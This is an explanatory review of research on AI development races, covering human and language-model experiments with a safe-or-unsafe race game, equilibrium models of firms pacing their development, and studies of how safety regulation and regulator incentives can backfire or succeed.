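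The models so far assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks instead. On a grid where each developer has four or eight neighbours, the results barely change. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour falls for almost all levels of risk, in both short and long races. It falls further if a developer's contacts tend to be linked to each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. The AI industry has hubs, but the simulated populations had at least 100 members, and a contest among five large companies has too few members to form much of a network.

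### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, turned the model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through the platform Prolific, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other person. A Safe choice moved the company 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps, with the same round payoffs as in the example above. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.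 Players could see both sides' past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Always choosing Safe is a poor strategy in this game. Against a rival who does so, a player can win by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum setback risk is 90 percent. When the maximum is 10 or 60 percent, the equilibrium is to choose Unsafe in every round. At 90 percent, the best strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival, because staying half a step behind a reckless opponent avoids the risk of a setback. Choices should therefore change sharply between 60 and 90 percent.

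Participants chose Unsafe about equally often in the two conditions, 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.84). Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent. The other registered predictions concerned attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand by having each person choose one of six gambles. Those choices didn't predict behaviour in the race either.

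The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing how people had played the others. Its participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other treatments (p = 0.049 for each comparison, after correction). This is weak evidence that people choose Unsafe more often when the risk is lower. The group played months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

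The title's claim about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappears or reverses. The experiment therefore suggests that falling behind can encourage risk-taking, but doesn't establish that it generally does.

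The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This result held across the main exploratory models but narrowly missed significance in the registered type of analysis (p = 0.057). These findings don't isolate cause and effect, because both players' positions result from all their earlier choices.

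Fernández Domingos and Han can reproduce the rough pattern with an evolutionary model, but the model fits best at β = 0.01. At that value, a player copies a rival whose payoff is 50 higher only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Copying in the fitted population is therefore very noisy, and the fit gives little support to the sharp thresholds in the theory.

Such a game can show whether an incentive is strong enough to affect behaviour when the rules are simple and players can see the numbers. People were no safer in the 90 percent treatment than in the 60 percent one, which is a reason not to assume that developers will respond to risk at the point a formula predicts. If strangers tend to match a rival's recklessness over a £2 prize, companies in an industry could plausibly do the same.

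But the percentages don't transfer to companies. A participant had two minutes for each decision and could lose a few pounds, while a company has analysts, lawyers, investors and a reputation, which might make it more careful or make losing the race much worse for it. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people trade speed against danger to others, which is the central worry about AI.

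### Language models in the race

For language models the game is closer to the real question, since companies already use them as agents that make decisions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, with 60 player records per model, and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
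|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but averages don't show most of the difference in how they play. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Companies that all handed such decisions to one model would therefore behave much more uniformly than people do, and they would share any bad policy the model had.

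The language models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. It averaged 33 percent overall, so it must have mostly chosen Safe at 60 percent risk too, where the evolutionary model predicts 98 percent unsafe play. Choosing Safe there may still be reasonable. If the only options are always Safe and always Unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium once the maximum risk passes about 52 percent, and a model playing its own copy has good reason to expect the copy to make the same choice.

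Instructions also had a large effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, in six steps. From the most cautious description to the boldest, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's average share of Unsafe choices in this race is therefore a poor predictor of how it would act under a different operator's prompt. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

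It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model outside that group. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game. The seven models are stronger and may do better.

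Races with three to five players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither chose it steadily more often as competitors were added. The design can't isolate the effect of competition, because adding players also lowers the payoff from safety. The market benefit stays at 4 and the cost of safety at 1 for any number of players, so the round payoff when everyone is Safe falls from 1 with two players to 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

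When the executive was not described, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the executive was described as bold, the order reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. The same problem affects any estimate of the effect of position from the human data.

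On the GT-HarmBench benchmark, Cobben and colleagues found a similarly wide spread between models in one-off scenarios about AI risk. But cooperating in that benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas meant giving up something for the other party. In the race, choosing Safe also protects the player's own winnings, so a cautious model may be acting in its own interest. Claude Opus 5 switched from Unsafe to Safe as its own risk rose, which fits self-interest better than a general disposition to cooperate.

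## When rivals can slow down together

A company that doesn't trust its rivals can still slow down for a while, see whether they follow, and speed up again if they don't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this strategy is enough for two profit-maximising firms to develop AI at a safe pace without government intervention. They wrote the paper in response to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier".

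### Racing and pacing

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, rises with the distance between the two. After a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

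Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β. Its own racing makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's racing makes them shrink at rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β, which must be below the discount rate r for the firms' total value to be finite.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold and then advance at the threshold's speed, g. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause until it reaches their level. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. Both strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold.

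### Two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in an effective hazard, λ. It is the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard. For each unit of current profit, a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold is worth

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

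Pacing gives a higher payoff than racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, pacing can't last, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff from both firms racing, whatever its rival does.

If a firm is ahead and its rival will never slow down, slowing from 1 to g avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, with no slowdown by the rival to offset the loss. The firm therefore races unless λ is above (1 − g)α.

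| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one of the paper's numerical cases, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, yet racing is an equilibrium. Suppose a firm at the threshold leads by 0.1 and slows to speed g until the other catches up. If the other firm then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 from never slowing. If the other firm paces once it is level, the leader gets 0.370. As in the stag hunt, each firm needs assurance about what the other will do next.

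The upper cutoff is α/(α − β) times the lower one, so the range of hazards with two equilibria is widest where profits depend mostly on being ahead. With time measured in years and α = 2, β = 1.95 and g = 0.5, both firms would be better off pacing once the hazard passes 0.025 a year. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year.

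Firms can also base their choices on past behavior. For example, they can pace until either one departs from the agreed path, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing under the same condition as before, that pacing is worth more than racing. But history-dependent strategies can also support more dangerous cooperation. When r + λ is below α, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

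### Losses and leads

Below the lower cutoff both firms prefer to race, so assurance wouldn't help. They prefer it partly because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also bore some of society's losses. The effect is easy to calculate for a constant hazard. If a disaster also cost each firm a sum equal to its value under pacing, the cutoffs in the numerical case would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.45. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

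The firms differ only in their starting positions, but that difference can be enough to prevent pacing. In the numerical case, a leader at the threshold does better to race forever than to slow down at once if its lead is above about 0.29. With a lead of that size, it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. The leader has to let its rival catch up before both can pace, so a larger lead gives it more to lose. In the Armstrong race, by contrast, a lead made the leader more careful.

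Firms may also start too far above the threshold to pause. In the same example, firms that are level with each other pause if they are less than about 0.65 above it and race on if they are further away. Waiting for safety to catch up from 0.65 above the threshold would still end in disaster about 93 percent of the time. So even above the upper cutoff, the pacing strategy doesn't guarantee a safe outcome from every starting point.

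### Faster safety progress

Faster safety progress (a higher g) lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. It also lowers the effective hazard, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, so the net effect favours pacing.

In the numerical case, the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. If g increases from 0.5 to 0.8, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45, but the upper cutoff falls further, from 1 to 0.4. The hazard is then above the cutoff, so racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard rises by only 3 for each unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, because the danger a firm adds by racing becomes tiny along with the growth it gains. Safety research can therefore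 leave each firm with little growth to lose by holding back, and both may still race because each expects the other to.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. The rival can then race too, but it won't catch up.

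If the hazard is always below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag. With the strongly competitive firms described above (α = 2, β = 1.95, g = 0.5), a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 9 months |
| 50% | 3.1 years |

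A lag of a few months is enough to undermine pacing when the hazard is low, but matters little when the hazard is high. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if it could do so in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by giving an outside evaluator a permanent place inside the company. They assume, however, that undeployed models are harmless. If such models could cause a disaster before release, firms would have less reason to race in secret, because the danger would come before the profits, but any secret race that did happen would be more harmful.

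### If stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh had studied firms that advance at full speed until they stop and can never restart. In that model only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. Keeping α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, the values for each unit of current profit at two constant hazards are:

| | Hazard 1.5 | Hazard 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
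| Both stop | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both race forever | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Race on after the rival has stopped | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Stop while the rival races on | 0.18 | 0.15 |

At a hazard of 1.5 this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm stops for good, the other does better to continue alone, and the first can't respond. Neither stops, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. If firms can restart and see each other's moves immediately, a firm can't get 0.40 by continuing alone, because its rival would resume at once. It would get 0.29 from the renewed race, so both prefer to stay stopped. The threat to resume is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival when the hazard is below α.

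At a hazard of 2.5, making stops permanent helps end the race. Once one firm has stopped for good, the other does best to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, and with perfect monitoring both firms stop immediately in every equilibrium. This argument fails if the first firm can restart, because the second can't be sure its rival will stay stopped. Threats to resume can then keep a race going after permanent stopping would have ended it.

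Letting rivals resume after stopping therefore makes restraint possible at moderate hazards, where permanent stopping rules it out, but restraint is no longer guaranteed at high hazards. Fudenberg and Koh stated in July that reversibility could either encourage or discourage restraint, and left the details to later work. The September paper doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility, because it also adds a moving safety threshold and danger that continues after a stop.

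Poor monitoring weakens the guarantee even when stopping is permanent. In one example, with r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard of 1, an endless race becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm prefers to stop second because the extra development leaves it slightly ahead. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. The expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the detection lag, because a shorter lag makes stopping second less valuable.

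Better monitoring can also do harm if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Suppose each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If detection takes 3 units of time on average, rational firms can still coordinate on stopping immediately. If it takes 1 unit, the firms race forever in every equilibrium, because each loses so little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped that neither will stop without it. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average detection time falls below about 0.56.

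### Deploying at an expected loss

An example shows how Tan's suicide region grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a system that would decide the race is worth V and works safely with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each side D. Then

- leading gives 0.8V − 0.2D − 10
- following gives −0.2D.

Leading is better whenever V exceeds 12.5, regardless of D, but its expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds 12.5 + 0.25D. With D = 100, a developer deploys at an expected loss whenever V is between 12.5 and 37.5. With D = 500, this suicide region extends up to 137.5.

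At V = 30 and D = 100, leading gives −6 and following gives −20. Tan gets −20 by assuming that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, and a world in which nobody deploys is worth 0, waiting gives −20q, so deploying is better only if q is above 0.3. With D = 500, deploying gives −86 and waiting gives −100q, so q must be above 0.86. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter deployment, unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan contrasts the AI race, where q = 1, with a nuclear standoff in which waiting preserves the peace, where q = 0, but pacing depends on the cases in between.

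Tan derives two remedies from the same calculation. When both sides' losses are counted, deployment at D = 100 is worthwhile only if V exceeds 62.5. Developers would wait for V to reach that threshold if whoever deployed an unsafe system owed an extra 200, or if the follower received 40 percent of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin and recommends liability mainly for smaller disasters.

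Tan is more pessimistic about monitoring than Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's model, verification eases the race in its early stages, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result because its race has no finish line, so a firm that speeds up always has future profits to lose. If the first firm to reach some capability could shut its rival out for good, the rival's threat to race afterwards would come too late to deter it.

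### How much the prize adds

Gan puts numbers on the incentive to race, with three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Slower research leaves more time to accumulate safety knowledge. The measure is a hurdle: how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab would accept it. A common rule for all labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which only covers the cost of waiting. A racing lab demands about 8.3 points:

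| Part of the hurdle | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 0.25 |
| Danger that falls on the other labs | 0.5 |
| Better chance of winning the prize | 7.5 |

The second part arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The third part is a residual. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the value of a head start so that this is an equilibrium. The 7.5 is therefore calculated from the assumed speed and the other two parts, not measured from what labs want. If racing labs would develop the decisive systems in less than about 13 months, no value of a head start produces the assumed speed.

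In the main calibration, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The best common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. It is close to a halt, allowing only 0.06 percent of computing power to go to research. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent.

The two causes of racing amplify each other, so the share that Gan assigns to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Without the contest for the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still compete but each counts all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if it is removed second.

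Gan's calibration also suggests that results for two firms may be too optimistic. When labs race, the risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule level, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, but the risk falls only to 57 percent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

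The accord could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Without that limit, safer labs race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, which cancels part of the benefit. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also respond to safety progress, but they can't control its speed, so the model leaves out the choice to neglect safety work or leave it to a rival.

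Gan's conclusion about the accord also depends on each lab choosing its speed once and never changing it, so labs can't reward a rival for holding back or respond when it speeds up. If labs can adjust their speeds, outside auditors could support pacing by revealing internal progress before release. The other labs would need to see the auditors' findings, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

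## Regulators, developers and rules that backfire

Where rivals can't sustain restraint on their own, a government can require it. But several companies often contribute to one AI product, and lawmakers have to decide which of them must do the safety work. For example, a company that sells note-taking software to hospitals may build it on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047, which did not become law, all distinguish between these two kinds of company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of them.

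### Two firms and one product

A regulator first announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for a general developer and a specialist. The two firms then bargain over how to share the revenue. The general developer brings the technology to safety level g, and the specialist adapts it and brings it to a final level f, which can't be lower than g. If either firm walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version safety is the only thing customers pay for, and it has no upper limit. If the general developer's share of revenue is δ, the payoffs are

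- general developer: δrf − c₀g²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rf − c₁(f − g)².

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Doubling a firm's safety work quadruples its cost.

The solution starts with the specialist, which moves last. Without rules, it adds safety until another unit would cost more than it earns, so it adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) whatever the general developer has done. The general developer anticipates this and, by the same reasoning, chooses g = δr/(2c₀). With r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and an equal split, each firm supplies 0.25, final safety is 0.5, and each firm gets 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

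Now suppose the law requires a final safety level of 0.49 and binds only the specialist. The product already meets that standard, but the rule lowers final safety to 0.49. The general developer can now supply nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference to sell the product. The general developer earns half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost, while the specialist spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245 and barely breaks even.

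Laufer and colleagues say a rule backfires when it leaves final safety lower than no rule would. With an equal split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by a quarter. Lower floors have no effect, because the general developer would lose more revenue than it saved.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist backfires in every game of this form, provided that costs are quadratic, customers pay for safety and each firm receives some of the revenue. Without regulation, the general developer invests in safety until the last bit of work earns only what it costs. If a floor is just below the final safety level reached without regulation, the specialist will replace whatever the general developer leaves out, so the general developer can cut its safety work slightly and save money while losing almost no revenue. This reasoning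 is simple enough to suggest that the result extends beyond quadratic costs. The theorem doesn't imply that most floors backfire, and a floor above the unregulated level can't, because a product that complies is safer than before.

### Renegotiating the split

The firms might change how they split revenue once they learn of the rule. In an appendix, Laufer and colleagues let them choose the split that maximises the sum of their payoffs. With a floor of 0.49, the general developer takes 87.75 percent of the revenue and supplies 0.245 of safety instead of none, but safety is still 0.49. The general developer's payoff is 0.370 and the specialist's is zero.

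The appendix supports this result by comparing 0.370 with the 0.1875 that the general developer gets without rules. Because the firms choose the share jointly, it should have compared 0.370 with their unregulated total of 0.375, which is slightly higher. The result still holds, because once the floor exists, the general developer supplies its usual amount only if its share is below about 4 percent or almost exactly 100 percent, and with those shares the total is at most 0.27.

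Bargaining reduces the problem. With a floor of 0.42, the firms can cut the general developer's share to 32 percent. The developer then does so little safety work that it would gain nothing overall by stopping, and final safety stays at 0.5. If the firms always choose the split with the highest total, only floors above about 0.44 backfire.

However, a bargain that maximises the joint payoff but leaves one side with nothing is strange. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, the general developer takes 25.5 percent when the floor is 0.49. Each firm then gets 0.125, a third less than without the rule, and their product is also less safe.

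### Rules that both firms would want

The same game contains rules that benefit everyone in it. Here are the results of several rules with an equal split:

| Floor on general developer | Floor on specialist | General developer supplies | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
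| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Floors of 0.5 and 1 double safety and raise both payoffs by a third. The firms couldn't achieve this with a promise, because the floors give each firm a commitment that it can't make alone. If the specialist promised to match 0.5 from the general developer, it would do better to add only 0.25, for a payoff of 0.3125. That would leave the general developer with 0.125, so it wouldn't supply 0.5.

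Laufer and colleagues prove a general version for small changes. Suppose a regulator sets the general developer's floor slightly above its unregulated choice and raises the floor on final safety by twice as much, so that each firm has to do the same amount of extra work. Each firm's share of the revenue from its own extra work roughly covers the cost of that work, and it also receives a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra work at no cost to itself. Both firms therefore gain under any split that gives each of them some of the revenue.

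In the unit example, if each firm must supply half the final safety, both do better than without rules for any final floor between 0.5 and 1.5. Their payoffs peak at a floor of 1, so both would oppose a regulator who wanted a higher floor, perhaps to protect outsiders, even if the higher floor still left them better off than no law.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may sometimes ask for regulation because they need a way to commit. Firms could also commit by writing the safety levels into a private contract, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version that their safety floors work like a contract with more terms than a revenue split. The firms wouldn't need a regulator for this purpose if a court could verify the safety levels. If a court couldn't, a regulator might struggle to verify them too.

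The third row of the table, which gets too little attention in the paper, shows that a strict rule on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1. The rule is inefficient, because the specialist bears most of the cost and the firms' total payoff is 0.41 instead of 0.5, but it doesn't backfire. Writing in Fast Company Middle East about a later version of the research, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer argues that debates over which single company is best placed to prevent harm miss the point. The model supports him on efficiency, but for safety alone, how strict a rule is can matter more than which company it targets.

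### When customers also pay for performance

In the full model, each firm invests in performance P as well as safety S, at a cost of aP² + bS² + 2kPS. A positive k means that working on one makes the other more expensive. If customers pay r_P and r_S for a unit of each, the revised paper's backfiring theorem requires, for both firms,

k < min(√(ab), a·r_S/r_P, b·r_P/r_S).

This condition ensures that the firms invest in both attributes without rules. With unit costs and revenues, it is k < 1. The theorem on mutual gains also requires k to be above the negative of that bound, which here means k > −1. If performance and safety strongly support each other, the firms may already get most of the floors' benefits from the market.

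As printed, the backfiring theorem sets the specialist's floor just below the general developer's unregulated safety level. This seems to be a slip, since the proof is meant to use a floor just below the final level. In the unit example, a floor just under 0.25 would have no effect.

Laufer and colleagues also solved the game numerically for 105,651 pairs of floors, with k = 0, unit costs and an equal split. They found one region where rules backfire and another where rules benefit both firms. They then solved another 49,686 games with varying splits to see what the firms would choose under three bargaining rules. The revised paper reports backfiring under all three. In the first version, one caption says that no backfiring is visible when the firms maximise their total payoff, but another caption reports it. The disagreement may be due to the grid, which tested the specialist's floor only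 in steps of 0.05 and could easily miss a narrow range just below 0.5.

These counts describe a simple game in detail but don't measure how often actual laws backfire. The simulations are more useful for showing how developers divide the work. When only the specialist faces a floor, the general developer works on performance and leaves safety to the specialist. In an example with three specialists in different fields, a common floor of 1.2 lowers safety in two of the fields. A uniform standard can therefore be weak in one field and demanding in another.

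### What the result depends on

The model assumes that firms always follow the rules. Suppose instead that a specialist can miss its safety floor, sell the product anyway and face an expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught). The floor can then backfire even with very weak enforcement. With a floor of 0.49 and an equal split, an expected fine of 0.0001 is enough. The general developer cuts its safety work from 0.25 to 0.23, and the specialist, which would otherwise have stopped at 0.48, adds the missing 0.01 because doing so costs it almost nothing.

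Stricter rules need real enforcement, but they may not need to cover both firms. If a floor of 1 applies only to the specialist, an expected fine below about 0.036 leaves safety at 0.5, because the specialist accepts the fine instead of complying. With an expected fine of 0.0625, the specialist complies only if the general developer supplies at least 0.5. The general developer finds this worthwhile, and both firms get 0.25, as they would with floors on both. Because the specialist could credibly choose a moderate fine over compliance, the general developer can't push the whole cost onto it. The argument for regulating both firms therefore depends partly on the assumption that penalties are too severe for anyone to risk.

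The assumption that revenue rises with safety matters even more. If customers pay nothing for safety, firms supply none without rules, so no rule can reduce it. With unit costs and an equal split, the largest possible loss is r/8, which shrinks as customers care less about safety. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry for faults that buyers notice, such as errors in clinical notes, than for harm to people other than the buyer. The gains from commitment also shrink, because safety floors help the firms only if customers pay for the extra safety.

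Backfiring also requires the specialist to see a shortfall and be able to repair it. If the firms chose their contributions simultaneously, an equilibrium in which each contributes 0.25 would survive a floor of 0.49, because a cut by the general developer would no longer prompt the specialist to do more. Expensive repairs limit the effect but don't remove it. If the specialist's safety work costs ten times as much, unregulated safety is 0.275, and a floor of 0.27 still lets the general developer cut its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.15. Some safety work may be impossible to add later. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting a model can degrade its existing safeguards, whereas their specialist can only add safety. They leave competition between general developers to later research. Such competition could weaken the result considerably, because a specialist facing a strict rule would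 have reason to buy from whichever developer had done more of the safety work.

### Giving the regulator a payoff

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator announces floors and makes no further decisions. But enforcement costs money, which a regulator might prefer to save. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat regulators as players alongside users and AI creators. Members of all three populations learn by copying more successful peers, as in the repeated races.

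Each encounter involves a user, a creator and a regulator. The user decides whether to trust and adopt the creator's AI system, and adopting it gains the user b if it is safe and εb if it isn't, where ε can be negative. The creator decides whether to pay c to make the system safe. The regulator decides whether to pay e for effective enforcement. If it does and the user adopts an unsafe system, the creator loses u and the regulator pays a further v to punish it. The regulator receives funding F whenever the user adopts the system, whether or not it enforces anything.

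Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of creators who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Trusting pays if y + ε(1 − y) is positive, and complying pays if uxz exceeds c. The regulator's gain from enforcing depends on the institutions around it:

| Arrangement | Regulator's gain from enforcing |
|---|---|
| Funding depends only on adoption | −e − x(1 − y)v |
| Government also pays R for each violator caught | −e + x(1 − y)(R − v) |
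| Users trust only regulators known to enforce (no R) | −e + xF − x(1 − y)v |

Under the first arrangement the gain is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing and creators stop complying. Heavier punishment doesn't help, because nobody imposes it. Users keep adopting AI systems only if an unsafe system is still better for them than none.

Rewarding regulators for catching violators gives them a reason to act only while there are violators to catch. Let e = 0.5, v = 1, R = 3, c = 0.5 and u = 1.5, and suppose all users trust. Regulators gain from enforcing only when more than a quarter of creators are unsafe, and creators gain from complying only when more than a third of regulators enforce. Full compliance can't last, because regulators would lose their rewards and enforce less. With a quarter of creators unsafe, users still have reason to trust if an unsafe system does less than three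 times as much harm as a safe one does good. This fits Alalawi and colleagues' conclusion that rewards produce some safe development and some trust when the technology isn't too risky for users.

Conditional trust can support full compliance, because a regulator that stops enforcing loses its users and therefore its funding. If all users trust, all creators comply and all regulators enforce, nobody gains by changing as long as F > e and u > c. But the payoffs also allow an outcome in which no one trusts regulators and no regulator enforces. With F = 2 and the other values as before, a regulator gains by enforcing only if the share of users willing to trust an enforcing regulator is more than a quarter when all creators comply, or more than half when none do. A new regulator in an industry where few creators comply therefore needs more public trust than it will need once most of them do.

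This solution works only if users know which regulators do their job and regulators' funding depends on adoption. The funding condition suits fee-funded private auditors better than a ministry with a fixed budget, and Alalawi and colleagues partly have such delegated enforcement in mind. The model contains no data, so it can identify incentives that would sustain enforcement but can't show that any existing regulator has them.

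*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gives the three roles to language models, and compares games where users can see regulators' reputations with games where they can't. Language models don't have to learn by copying, so they test the incentives in a different way. But as in the two-player race, their choices may depend heavily on the prompt.

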